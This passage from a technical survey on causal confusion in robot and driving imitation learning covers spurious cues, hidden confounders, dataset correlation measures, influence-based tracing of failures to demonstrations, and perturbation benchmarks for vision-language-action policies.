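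In the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues prove that a simulator can reduce the policy's total error to order Tε without more help from the expert. The simplest version of their method, ALICE, weights each recorded frame by the ratio of how often the policy meets it to how often the expert did. The 20 frames with a pedestrian and no light would get a weight of 10, and those with the light on would get a weight of 0. The light rule's error on the weighted data is 20%, which is its true failure rate on the road. In the hard regime there are no such frames to weight, so the policy needs an expert who can label new situations, as in DAgger.

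Spencer and colleagues then tested plain behavior cloning on standard simulated control tasks, with 25 expert trajectories for each. Its score was nearly always within the expert's margin of error. In HalfCheetah it earned 4,605 against the expert's 4,487, and in Hopper 3,258 against 3,554. Adding the previous action, the cue de Haan and colleagues had planted, changed the scores little in most tasks. In MountainCar, where de Haan's team had found the cue harmful, it raised the score from −107.8 to −105.4, with the expert at −99.6. Spencer and colleagues attribute earlier poor results to weaker optimization and the choice of network, and conclude that the common benchmarks are in the easy regime.

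Anyone who suspects a cue should therefore first train for longer and try another network. But the results don't show that such cues are harmless. With the previous action added, average reward fell from 5,349 to 4,451 in Walker2d and from 3,353 to 2,919 in Ant, though the spread between runs is too wide to tell whether those drops are real. Spencer and colleagues themselves say that these tasks are too easy to show what goes wrong in real robots.

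### What the causal description adds

The imperfect pedestrian detector is a good reason to keep the causal description. When the detector reports a pedestrian and the light is off, the expert is braking in 19 of 58 frames, or 33%. If someone had disconnected the light throughout, the expert would be braking in 190 of the 230 frames with a reported pedestrian, or 83%. So P(a | s) and P(a | do(s)) differ when s is what the network detects rather than what is really there. The camera image may contain the pedestrian, but the true scene is partly hidden from a network that sometimes misses pedestrians, so "limited model" and "confounder" describe the same fault here.

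Full coverage is also hard to get from real data. De Haan and colleagues measured how much each MountainCar input revealed about the expert's action once the previous state and action were known. The two true causes carried 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the planted cue carried 0.027. These values are small because the past almost completely determines all three inputs, so the recordings gave almost no basis for telling the causes from the cue. De Haan and colleagues conclude that finding the causes requires an intervention.

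Later experiments were also less reassuring than Spencer's benchmarks. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), plain behavior cloning struggled on CartPole and Reacher when the inputs included confusing features. Masking features chosen by varying the starting state worked nearly as well as removing the confusing ones by hand. Spencer and colleagues had found that plain cloning performed close to the expert on both tasks, even with the previous action added, so the outcome evidently depends on the cue and the training setup. Guo and colleagues describe a case in which the shortcut is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so no amount of data removes it.

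The dispute matters less for diagnosis than its tone suggests, because both accounts predict that switching the light while the pedestrian stays put will change what the confused policy does. Spencer's account better explains why the fault appears only in rollouts and when reweighting the data can help, while De Haan's is more useful to a developer deciding what to change in a test.

### When the expert knew something the policy cannot see

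Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning can fail even with infinite data if a variable that the policy can't observe influences both its inputs and the expert's action. *Shaking the foundations* similarly concludes that a model that treats its own actions as evidence is misled only if there is such a hidden confounder.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a policy learns when to accelerate from drone footage of highway traffic. The footage shows positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver was watching. In their simplified model, every quantity is 0 or 1, and the right action depends on the traffic and the tail light together. The driver always acts correctly and earns a reward of 1. Without the tail light, the driver's choices look random, with equal odds whatever the traffic. The policy therefore learns to choose at random and earns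 0.5 on average, which is the best any policy that sees only the traffic can do.

Dropping inputs can't help here, because the policy already has too little information. Zhang and colleagues prove that imitation is guaranteed to be possible only if some set of the policy's inputs accounts for every link between the expert's action and the outcome, apart from the action's own effect. The tail light affects both the expert's action and the outcome, and the drone records nothing that can substitute for it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the analysis to tasks with many decisions.

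The missing tail light at least shows up as poor predictions. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, study a less visible fault, in which something like wind disturbs several recorded actions in a row. (Two of them also worked on Spencer's paper, and they agree that de Haan's examples contain no real confounder.) In their model the recorded action is

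a_t = π_E(s_t) + u_t + u_{t−1},

where π_E(s_t) is what the expert intended and each u is a random gust that lasts two steps. The gust u_{t−1} also disturbed the previous action, so it has already helped to move the drone to its current position s_t.

Suppose the pilot always tries to correct the drone's full distance s_t from a straight line, so that π_E(s) = −s. When the drone is 2 m to the right, on average 1 m of that comes from the gust that is still blowing. The gust also pushes the recorded action 1 m to the right, so the average recorded correction is only 1 m. The clone therefore learns E[a | s] = −s/2, which corrects half the error. If the drone were placed at s by hand, the pilot would intend −s, which is E[a | do(s)]. In the same wind, the clone's average squared distance from the line is twice the pilot's. Its held-out squared error is still a quarter lower than that of the pilot's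 own rule, because the clone also predicts part of the wind.

Swamy and colleagues remove this bias with an instrument, a variable that affects the input but has no connection with the hidden noise. The previous state s_{t−1} qualifies, since the gust u_{t−1} came after it. One of their two methods, DoubIL, works as follows:

1. Clone the expert in the usual way.
2. From each recorded state, simulate one step with the cloned policy. The simulated next state no longer carries the gust in the recording.
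3. Train a second policy to predict the next recorded action from the simulated state.

In tests on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated walking robots, with added noise that carried over from one step to the next, both methods matched the expert's intended actions more closely than cloning did. On the walking robots, they came near the expert's performance when they had enough data. The difference between the cloned and the corrected policy at s equals the average hidden noise there, so it can also be used for diagnosis. In the drone example, it is −s/2 − (−s) = s/2. A large difference that persists with plenty of data suggests a hidden confounder, provided that the noise adds to the action and fades before the instrument's time step.

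Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, combined hidden noise with knowledge that only the expert had. In their simulated airline, the expert knew the seasonal demand but not the fluctuating costs that also affected prices. Plain cloning earned little more than a random policy, and giving it the history did not help. A policy corrected only for the noise did better, but it could only assume average demand. Their method also inferred demand from older history and did best, but its advantage nearly vanished when the noise lasted 20 steps. They note that developers generally can't verify how long the noise lasts. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, propose a test for whether a candidate instrument is valid.

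Removing the visible cue, the drone's position, would make the policy worse. The wind affects the position, but the pilot also steers by it, so a policy without it could not correct its course at all. In the mazes of Tagor and colleagues, by contrast, a hidden wind affected a compass reading that influenced neither the robot's movement nor the expert's choices. Policies that used the compass almost never reached the goal, and excluding it helped, since the expert had never needed it.

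Hidden information does further harm if its distribution changes after training. For example, a carer who dresses patients with one injured arm might start with the left sleeve 70% of the time, in recordings that don't show which arm is injured. The carer may be starting with the injured side, if 70% of the patients had injured left arms, or with the healthy side, if only 30% did. A robot that learns the wrong rule will start with the wrong sleeve for every patient, even if it can see the injury. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) proves that such ambiguity can arise when the hidden fact affects what counts as success but not how the world responds to actions. If success doesn't depend on the hidden fact, and the demonstrations cover every case met in use, any policy that reproduces the expert's overall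 pattern of states and actions is optimal.

### From the observed pattern to the next test

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Many errors on the training demonstrations | Network too small or undertrained | Train longer, then try a larger or different network |
| Few training errors, many held-out errors | Too few demonstrations | Retrain with more and more varied demonstrations |
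| Low average error, but wrong whenever the expert changes action | Spurious cue | Change the suspected cue while the rest of the scene stays the same |
| Good start, gradual departure, more failures on longer tasks | Ordinary covariate shift | Restart from an expert state shortly before the failure |
| Actions that fall between two clusters of expert actions | Averaging | Check that either action would do, then train a policy that can represent both |
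| Failures that follow glare, distance or color | Perception error | Supply the true scene, or make the key object easier to see |
| Different expert actions in situations that look identical to the policy | Missing information | Have the expert do the task with only the policy's inputs |
| Good predictions, but weaker or stronger corrections than the expert intends | Hidden noise in both states and actions | Ask the expert about single states, or compare cloning with an instrument-based policy |

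## Finding candidate cues in the training data

Before changing one cue and leaving the rest of the scene alone, an investigator has to choose which cue to change, and a single camera image contains thousands of candidates. Records of how people collected the demonstrations usually narrow these to a short list, because a spurious cue has to correlate with the expert's actions in the training data.

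### How people made the demonstrations

For each batch of demonstrations, the developer records the demonstrator, machine, location, time, camera, camera position, and tasks. The developer then asks, for each of the policy's inputs, whether the expert would have acted differently if only that input had changed. If not, but the input still varied with the expert's actions, it goes on the list of candidate cues.

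Recording times matter but are easy to leave out. Xing and colleagues examined three parts of Open X-Embodiment, the pooled robot dataset. In one from Berkeley, people moved around behind the robot during recording, so the background changed along with the task. In CMU Stretch, each scene had its own tasks. In Language Table, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so it was harmless.

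Simple counts can reveal a lot. For the task of pulling a book from a shelf, the *CUPID* team recorded 120 demonstrations:

| | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Book alone, pulled horizontally | 60 | 0 |
| Another book on top, pulled vertically | 20 | 40 |

Half of all the pulls are horizontal, but the share is 75% in demonstrations against a white background and zero in those against a dark background. The background is a candidate cue because it correlates with pull direction, even though the expert would have pulled the same way in front of any background. Problems are likely in the combinations for which the table shows few or no recordings.

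### Suspects that keep coming back

The same cues recur across projects. Most of them also have a proper use, so a developer can't simply delete everything on the list.

| Field | Suspect | Why it accompanies the expert's action | Proper use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Brake light, other dashboard signals | The expert's last action switched it on | Little or none |
| Driving | The car's speed and acceleration | A stopped car mostly stays stopped, and a moving one mostly keeps moving | Judging braking distance |
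| Driving | Past path, past commands, earlier camera frames | Experts tend to keep doing the same thing | Estimating how other road users move |
| Driving | Turn command, lane centerline, target point | The expert follows the planned route | Knowing where to go |
| Manipulation | Camera position, background, lighting | Each lab or session had its own setup and tasks | Camera position helps in locating objects |
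| Manipulation | Object colors, layout, bystander objects | Each task had its own props | Finding the target and avoiding obstacles |
| Manipulation | The target's usual place | The target was nearly always there | Little, once the target is in view |
| Manipulation | Joint readings, starting pose | The expert made similar movements from a similar start | Precise control |

The lane centerline is the least obvious candidate cue in driving. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes a planner that scored well in open-loop evaluation on the nuPlan benchmark by following a selected centerline while largely ignoring other road users. The type of network also matters. *OmniDrive* (2025) reports that large language models used as driving planners tend to overfit more easily to the car's own motion.

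A robot's readings of its own position can cause similar problems. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025), policies given joint and pose readings overfit to the training movements. In real-world tasks, average success rose from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% at new horizontal positions when policies did not receive these readings. Those policies used wide-angle wrist cameras to make up for the missing input, so a robot without such cameras might do worse. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) raises the related possibility that a two-armed robot selects which hand to use based on its starting pose.

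Objects and their positions are easy to overlook as cues because the target is one of those objects. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes policies that grasp the top object regardless of the instruction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that in one part of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks, each target object appears with its own set of bystander objects. A policy can therefore identify the task from the objects on the table without using the instruction.

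### Measuring how much a cue reveals

Counting co-occurrences is enough for two backgrounds, but a dataset with dozens of cameras, scenes and tasks needs a single measure of dependence. Xing and colleagues divide the observation into task-relevant factors u, such as the instruction and the object's position, and task-irrelevant factors v, such as the viewpoint and the background. A shortcut can arise when u and v are dependent in the training data.

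Their measure uses entropy (H), the uncertainty about a variable in bits. A variable with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with eight has 3 bits. The mutual information I(u, v) is how many bits knowing v removes from the uncertainty about u. Xing and colleagues normalize it as 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)), which is 0 if u and v are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

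Suppose two labs contribute equally to a dataset. They have no tasks or viewpoints in common, and within each lab the task and the viewpoint are independent. The normalized value then follows in four steps:

1. To specify a task, one bit identifies the lab, and the rest is the average uncertainty within a lab. So H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2.
2. In the same way, H(v) = 1 + (H(v₁) + H(v₂))/2.
3. The viewpoint reveals which lab made the recording, which is worth one bit about the task. Within a lab it reveals nothing more, so I(u, v) = 1.
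4. Let C be the sum of the four within-lab entropies. The normalized value is 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4/(C + 4).

If each lab has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the value is 1. If each has eight equally common tasks and eight equally common viewpoints, the four entropies are 3 bits each, C is 12, and the value is 4/16 = 0.25.

With one task per lab, the viewpoint is enough to identify the task. In the more varied dataset, which has eight tasks per lab, the viewpoint still provides one full bit of information, but that only narrows sixteen tasks down to eight, so a policy that ignored the instruction would make many errors in training.

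By the same reasoning, pooling data from more labs makes the problem worse. With 27 equally sized labs that share no tasks or viewpoints, the viewpoint gives log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits of information about the task. Even if every lab has 3 bits of variety in both tasks and viewpoints, the normalized value rises from 0.25 to 0.61.

Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound for datasets that overlap, but it doesn't hold in general. Suppose two labs both record tasks A and B from the left and from the right. In one lab, 99% of the recordings show task A and, independently, 99% come from the left. The other lab has the reverse proportions. Because the labs share every task and viewpoint, the bound gives 0, but the true value is about 0.86. The bound depends on which values the labs share, not on how evenly they share them. A few recordings from a second viewpoint therefore do little to break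 a correlation.

On the bookshelf counts, the measure is 0.48 for the background and the direction of the pull, and 1 for the book on top and the direction of the pull.

Entropies are hard to calculate for raw camera images. A practical substitute is to train a policy without the input that should matter and see how well it does. *LangForce* (2026) did this with the instruction, using four groups of LIBERO tasks:

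| LIBERO group | Success with the instruction | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three groups, each scene has only one task, so the image alone is nearly enough. In the Goal group, ten tasks share one scene, and a success rate of 9.8% is about what a policy would get by picking a task at random. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) found the same contrast, and on another benchmark where the scene identifies the task, removing the instruction raised success by about 2.7 points. The problem also occurs in real data. On two large collections of robot recordings, *LangForce* found that a policy without instructions reached a training loss comparable to that of the full policy.

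### Open X-Embodiment and the experiments that followed

Xing and colleagues examined 27 parts of Open X-Embodiment that developers had selected for quality. They took the first image of each episode, converted it to a list of numbers with two pretrained vision networks, and measured how far apart the images were. The images within each part were far less varied than those in standard image collections. Even DROID, a recent part built for diversity, was less varied by several orders of magnitude. Images from different parts had very little visual overlap.

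The instructions overlapped little as well. Of 182,158 distinct tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one part, and only 3.7% of pairs of parts shared any task. Most parts had fewer than ten tasks. Some of this lack of overlap may come from different wordings for similar skills, since the instructions were closer in meaning than the images were in appearance.

These conditions are close to those of the two-lab example with a small C. They don't match exactly because the formula assumes that tasks and surroundings are independent within each part, and in the Berkeley and CMU Stretch recordings they aren't. The dependence in those recordings is stronger than the formula predicts.

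The policies that reached for a coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel fit this description. However, Xing and colleagues say their analysis doesn't identify which correlations such policies exploit, so the feature of the scene that triggered the wrong task is unknown.

To control the correlation themselves, the team used ten LIBERO tasks in which the arm puts a bowl on a plate and only the bowl's starting position differs. They split the tasks into two groups, rendered each group from its own range of camera angles, and trained three kinds of policy. They then tested the policies on each group's tasks from the other group's camera angles. People watched the rollouts and scored each one 1 if the robot attempted the task that matched the camera angle, 0.5 if its behavior was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

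When the two groups' angle ranges were narrow and far apart, the policies relied completely on the angle and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together made all three policies rely less on this shortcut. That reliance fell before the policies began to succeed, so a developer who tracks only the success rate could miss the improvement. More varied bowl positions also helped the two policies that received instructions, but not the third, a diffusion policy that received only images.

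Adding variety can also reduce performance. When the team increased the number of camera angles from two to ten, one for each task, the success rate of one policy, MiniVLA, fell to zero. Ten equally common tasks have an entropy of 3.32 bits. Two angles, one for each group of five tasks, provide 1 bit of information about the task, while ten angles provide all 3.32 bits, so the normalized value rises from 0.46 to 1.

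Newer policies still fail this kind of test. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary vision-language-action model never completed the instructed task from the swapped viewpoint and had a shortcut score of 0.73.

Xing and colleagues swapped the viewpoints on the real robot that had tied each instruction to a camera viewpoint, and measured a shortcut score of 0.6 and a success rate of 20%. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. The score fell to 0 and success rose to 75%, although the two original tasks still had one viewpoint each. If the three tasks are equally common, the normalized value falls only from 1 to about 0.52. Weakening the dependence between task and viewpoint was evidently enough here, though the team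 ran only ten trials per condition.

### Tracing a failure back to particular demonstrations

Sometimes the records are missing, or the list of suspects is too long. A developer can then start from a failure and look for the demonstrations that contributed most to it. The direct way is to remove one demonstration, train again and compare, but for 120 demonstrations that takes 120 training runs. Influence functions estimate the answer from a single trained policy:

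1. Choose a number f that describes the policy's behavior, such as the probability of a certain action.
2. Compute the gradient of the training loss on one demonstration z. Giving z more weight would push the policy's parameters in the opposite direction to this gradient.
3. Multiply the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian M, a matrix that describes the curvature of the total training loss. This adjusts the push for how strongly the rest of the data holds the parameters in place.
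4. Multiply by the gradient of f, to turn the change in the parameters into a change in behavior.

The result is −∇fᵀ M⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z), where ℓ(z) is the loss on demonstration z. If this result is positive, giving z more weight would increase f.

The estimate can be close for a very simple policy. Suppose a policy always steers at the average angle of its ten demonstrations. Nine of them steer at 0° and one at 10°, so the policy steers at 1°. With squared error, the influence of the 10° demonstration on the steering angle is 10 − 1 = 9. Dividing by the number of demonstrations gives a predicted reduction of 0.9° if that demonstration is removed, and the true reduction is 1°. The estimate is rougher for a large neural network because it relies on several approximations.

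For a robot, the outcome of interest is whether a rollout succeeds, which depends on the physical world as well as the policy, so there is no gradient to compute directly. *CUPID* therefore ran the policy 25 times and scored each rollout 1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action the robot took, it estimated how much each demonstration had raised or lowered the probability of that action. It summed these influences over each rollout, multiplied the sum by the rollout's score, and averaged the results over all rollouts to get a score for each demonstration. A demonstration scores low if it made the actions in failed rollouts more likely.

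In the bookshelf task, the lowest-scoring demonstrations showed horizontal pulling against a white background. The team removed low-scoring demonstrations and trained a new policy on the more balanced remainder. Against the white background, success rose from 11 to 21 of 25 rollouts (44% to 84%). Methods that rank demonstrations by quality hardly helped, because the horizontal pulls varied less and so looked like better data.

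The team also tried Demo-SCORE, which trains a classifier to tell images from successful rollouts apart from images from failed ones, then discards the demonstrations that look like failures. Every test had a white background, so the background couldn't distinguish success from failure. The book on top could, because the robot tended to fail when it was there. The classifier therefore appears to have associated failure with the stacked book. Discarding demonstrations on that basis removes the vertical pulls the policy most needs. Without the 20 that have a white background, every white-background demonstration would be a horizontal pull, and the correlation would be perfect. (The classifier was the *CUPID* team's own version of the method, trained on only 20 rollouts, so the original might do better with more data.)

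Influence scores avoid this mistake because they link the failures to the training data rather than to the successes. But they only yield a list of demonstrations, and a person must work out what those demonstrations have in common. In the bookshelf data, every horizontal pull has a white background and no book on top. The scores alone can't show whether the policy responds to the background or has seen too many horizontal pulls in scenes like the test scenes. *CUPID* had planted the correlation, so the answer was already known.

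Computing requirements used to limit the method to small policies. In *ATHENA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut the computation for a vision-language-action model trained on 50 tasks from 8,054.6 to 25.7 GPU-hours. Average success on six real-robot tasks rose from 60% to 68% after they discarded a third of the demonstrations. They did not measure reliance on any cue, so it is still unknown how well the faster method finds spurious correlations.

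### A cue in the data may go unused

All these measurements of the data show which cues a policy could have learned, but only testing the policy can show which ones it uses. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several vision-language-action models on identical demonstrations in which a visual cue perfectly predicted the task. They then swapped the cues and counted how often each policy attempted the task that went with the cue.

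| Model | Followed the camera viewpoint | Followed the background color |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language network | 45% | 100% |
| π0 | 99% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 100% |

SmolVLA never followed the cue, but it was also a poor policy, completing the instructed task in only 10% of the viewpoint tests and 5% of the background tests. Cue-following can also vary with the random seed used in training. In another version of SmolVLA, the rate of following the viewpoint averaged 17%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across three training runs that differed only in seed.

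How easily a network can pick up a cue seems to matter as much as how well the cue predicts the task. On a real robot, Gerigk and colleagues paired a green cup with the right-hand target and a purple cup with the left-hand one. With the cups swapped, SmolVLA never followed the color, and the version with the older network did so in 17.5% of trials. They then added a blue towel to the background of the purple-cup demonstrations. The towel added no information, since the cup's color already identified the task, but the rate rose to 27.5% for SmolVLA and 100% for the version with the older network. Each figure comes from one trained policy and 40 trials.

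Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, describe the same effect in general terms: a policy may learn an easily extracted feature even when another feature predicts the action better. That would explain why the bookshelf policy often followed the background although the book on top was the better predictor. Xing and colleagues suggest a mechanism based on a simple linear model. At the start of training, the more widely an input varies, the more strongly the model is pulled toward it, so a large difference between camera views can outweigh a small difference between two instructions. A developer should therefore first test conspicuous cues, such as the background and the camera position, even if a subtler cue predicts the action just as well.

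## Testing a suspected cue by changing the input

To find out whether a policy uses a suspected cue, a developer changes the cue, leaves the rest of the scene alone, and checks whether the policy acts differently. In a simulator this takes four steps:

1. Fix the scene, including the positions of all objects, the robot's starting pose, the instruction and, if the policy samples its actions, the random seed.
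2. Copy the scene and change only the suspect cue, using a value that the policy met in training. If the trays in the demonstrations were red or blue, a red tray should become blue, since a purple one would be new to the policy.
3. Give the policy single frames from both versions and compare its actions. Nothing has to move, so a developer can do this for thousands of scenes.
4. Run rollouts from both versions and compare what happens.

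The effect of the cue is the average difference in the policy's behavior between the two versions of the input. For single frames, this is the average of π(c₁, z) − π(c₀, z) over many scenes, where c₁ and c₀ are the two versions of the cue and z is the rest of the input. For rollouts, it is P(outcome | do(c₁)) − P(outcome | do(c₀)), for an outcome such as success or reaching to the left. A spurious cue should have no effect on a sound policy.

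A policy that replays one fixed motion would also show no effect when the cue changes, so the developer needs a mirror test in which the real cause changes and the cue stays the same. In the braking example, the first test switches the brake light while the pedestrian stays in place, and the mirror test puts a pedestrian in the road while the light stays off. The light rule responds completely to the brake light and not at all to the pedestrian, while the expert does the reverse.

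What the policy does is often a better outcome to compare than whether it succeeds. If success falls when the tray changes color, the policy may have used the color, or the unfamiliar image may have disrupted it. If the arm moves smoothly to the side that went with the new color in training, disruption is an unlikely explanation.

### An example with two trays

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a block. In the demonstrations, the tray was red whenever the block was on the left and blue whenever it was on the right. The developer tests all four combinations of tray color and block position, with 50 rollouts each, and counts how often the arm reaches left.

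| Reaches to the left, out of 50 (invented data) | Red tray | Blue tray |
|---|---|---|
| Target on the left | 48 | 9 |
| Target on the right | 41 | 2 |

With the target on the left, changing the tray from blue to red raises the share of leftward reaches from 18% to 96%. With the target on the right, it raises the share from 4% to 82%. The tray's effect is 0.78 in both cases. Moving the target from right to left raises the share from 82% to 96% with a red tray and from 4% to 18% with a blue one, so the target's effect is 0.14. A sound policy would have a tray effect of 0 and a target effect of 1.

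The uncertainty follows from the four counts. A share p measured in n rollouts has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Each effect is the average of two differences and uses all four cells, so its variance is a quarter of the sum of the four variances:

(0.0384 + 0.1476 + 0.1476 + 0.0384) / 50 / 4 = 0.00186

The square root is 0.043, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about ±0.08 for both effects. The 95% intervals are about 0.70 to 0.86 for the tray's effect and about 0.06 to 0.22 for the target's. The policy relies mainly on the tray but also responds a little to the target.

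An ordinary test would use only the two combinations from the demonstrations, where the arm reaches to the correct side in 96 of 100 rollouts. In the other two, it does so in 18 of 100.

### Moving objects in a driving policy's input

Changing one object in a camera image is hard because other parts of the image must change too. If a traffic cone moves, it needs a new shadow, and whatever stood behind it has to appear. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) avoids this problem with a driving policy for the CARLA simulator that receives a list of objects instead of images. Each entry gives an object's class, its speed, and a box showing its position and orientation. The policy also receives the route, the speed limit and a coarse road map. Researchers can move a cone by changing a few numbers. Because the list comes directly from the simulator, a misread image can't be the reason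 for a bad plan.

The policy learned from about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, a rule-based program. Its driving score on the Bench2Drive routes was 92.4, compared with 97.0 for PDM-Lite. On the longer official validation routes, it did much worse than PDM-Lite, scoring 28.6 against 61.6 on a version of the score adjusted for route length. Gerstenecker and colleagues then changed the policy's inputs to find out why.

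| Change to the input | What the policy planned | Likely source in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Construction site moved to the opposite lane or beside the road | Swerved as if the site were still in its lane | Too little variety in obstacles |
| Cones removed, warning sign left in the lane | Drove on toward the sign | Every construction site had cones |
| Car placed closer to the site | Changed lanes too gradually and would have hit the site | The expert always changed lanes in the same way |
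| Car turned toward the passing lane, with traffic coming | Sped up to normal driving at about 10–15 degrees | The expert turned out only when the road was clear |
| Car placed at various distances from a parked car about to pull out | Slowed in advance, but planned 36 km/h when closer than 6 m | The layout of parked cars gives the event away |
| Speed limit raised while a pedestrian crosses | Planned to stop closer to the pedestrian | Faster cars need longer to brake |

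The first two rows are a mirror test and a cue test. In the mirror test, moving the site did not change whether the car swerved, although the obstacle's location should determine this. The cue test removed the cones, which shouldn't be necessary for swerving, and the policy then ignored the obstacle because it had learned to swerve at cones.

The car's angle is a feedback cue, like the brake light, because during a rollout it shows only that the policy has begun to turn the car. Training had included examples with the car slightly shifted and rotated, which reduced the fault but did not remove it.

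The policy didn't receive the car's own speed, so it used the speed limit as a proxy. A car that is already moving slowly may therefore stop braking, or even accelerate, to match the braking pattern the policy learned for that speed limit. Gerstenecker and colleagues had tried adding the car's speed as an input, but causal confusion then hurt performance more than the extra information helped.

Some failures had causes other than spurious cues. The car scraped along fences because its input didn't include them, and it clipped obstacles because the expert had passed so close to them that a small error was enough to cause contact.

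Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend changing the training data before changing the network. They suggest adding new kinds of obstacles, more varied lane changes and event timings, wider safety margins, and larger shifts of the car's position, but they did not test whether these changes work. They expect the findings to carry over to camera-based policies in CARLA, because most of the faults come from the data and expert that these policies share, but say that some may be specific to that simulator. The tests cover only a few scenes, and the result for the turned car comes from four scenarios. The tests show that the policy can follow these cues, but not how many of its crashes the cues cause.

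### Perturbation benchmarks for robot arms

Robotics researchers have built benchmarks by altering familiar tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns the LIBERO tasks into 10,030 variants, each of which alters one of seven aspects of the task. Policies train only on the ordinary demonstrations and are then tested on the variants. The table gives success rates for two policies tested in *LIBERO-Plus* and two tested in *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

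| What changes | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | CogACT2 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard LIBERO) | 94.2% | 97.1% | 96.9% | 99.4% |
| Camera position | 13.8% | 56.4% | 78.4% | 91.1% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0% | 31.9% | 73.6% | 93.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8% | 79.5% | 80.8% | 95.5% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 88.7% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Background | 81.4% | 93.3% | 94.1% | 99.4% |
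| Image noise | 79.0% | 75.8% | 89.0% | 95.9% |
| Object layout | 68.9% | 74.2% | 84.5% | 90.2% |
| All variants | 53.6% | 69.6% | 84.4% | 94.6% |

Both older policies lost most of their success when the starting pose changed, and π0 also lost most of its success when the camera moved. CogACT2 lost little in either case. But a drop in one of these rows doesn't prove that a policy relied on a spurious cue. Locating an object requires information about the camera's position, so moving the camera also removes information the policy could properly use. *RoboSeed* (2026) adds that the categories differ in difficulty, so comparing them does not establish causes.

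The layout tests are more informative because Fei and colleagues tested adding unfamiliar objects and moving the target separately. Five policies, including π0, performed only slightly worse with the added objects but much worse when the target moved. This suggests that the policies had learned where the target usually stood. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a policy that dropped a can of soup on the floor after they moved its basket five centimeters.

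Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, varied the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings. OpenVLA and π0 had scored above 90% on standard LIBERO but fell to zero when objects swapped positions, and π0.5 reached at most 38% on any group of tasks. In another test, the team told a policy to pick up the salad dressing, then replaced the bottle with a can of soup or removed it. The arm made nearly the same motion each time, closing on the soup or on empty air.

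Moving the target in measured steps gives more detailed evidence. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) found in *RageVLA* that π0.5 succeeded in 91% of episodes when the target stood 7 cm from its usual place, 60% at 14 cm, 40% at 21 cm, 11% at 28 cm and none at 35 cm. A policy that only reached for the usual place should have failed well before 14 cm, so π0.5 evidently also used its cameras, but only within a limited range.

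Scores on LIBERO-PRO are still much lower than on LIBERO-Plus. CogACT2 averages 63.2% over four kinds of change, and Liang and colleagues report 58.6% for π0.5. An average can hide the fault, because a policy that replays its training motions can still cope with reworded instructions and recolored objects. π0.5 scores 95.5% on reworded instructions and 85.4% on recolored objects, but 28.2% when objects move and 25.3% when the task changes. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with 93.0% on reworded instructions and 18.1% on moved objects. The smaller version of Singh and Kanjilal's policy does better, scoring 59% when objects move and 52% when the task changes. They trained it on demonstrations with rearranged scenes and gave it a list of object positions.

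The LIBERO-PRO results for new tasks are also hard to interpret without knowing which instruction the policy received. The benchmark's software takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. A test can therefore give the policy the old instruction and then count it as a failure for not doing the new task. In an independent test that Singh and Kanjilal cite, π0.5 succeeded in 4% of new tasks with the old instruction and 26% with the right one. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its model's 57.4% on new tasks with 0.75% for π0.5. The 0.75% comes from earlier published results, which may have this flaw, so the true gap is probably smaller.

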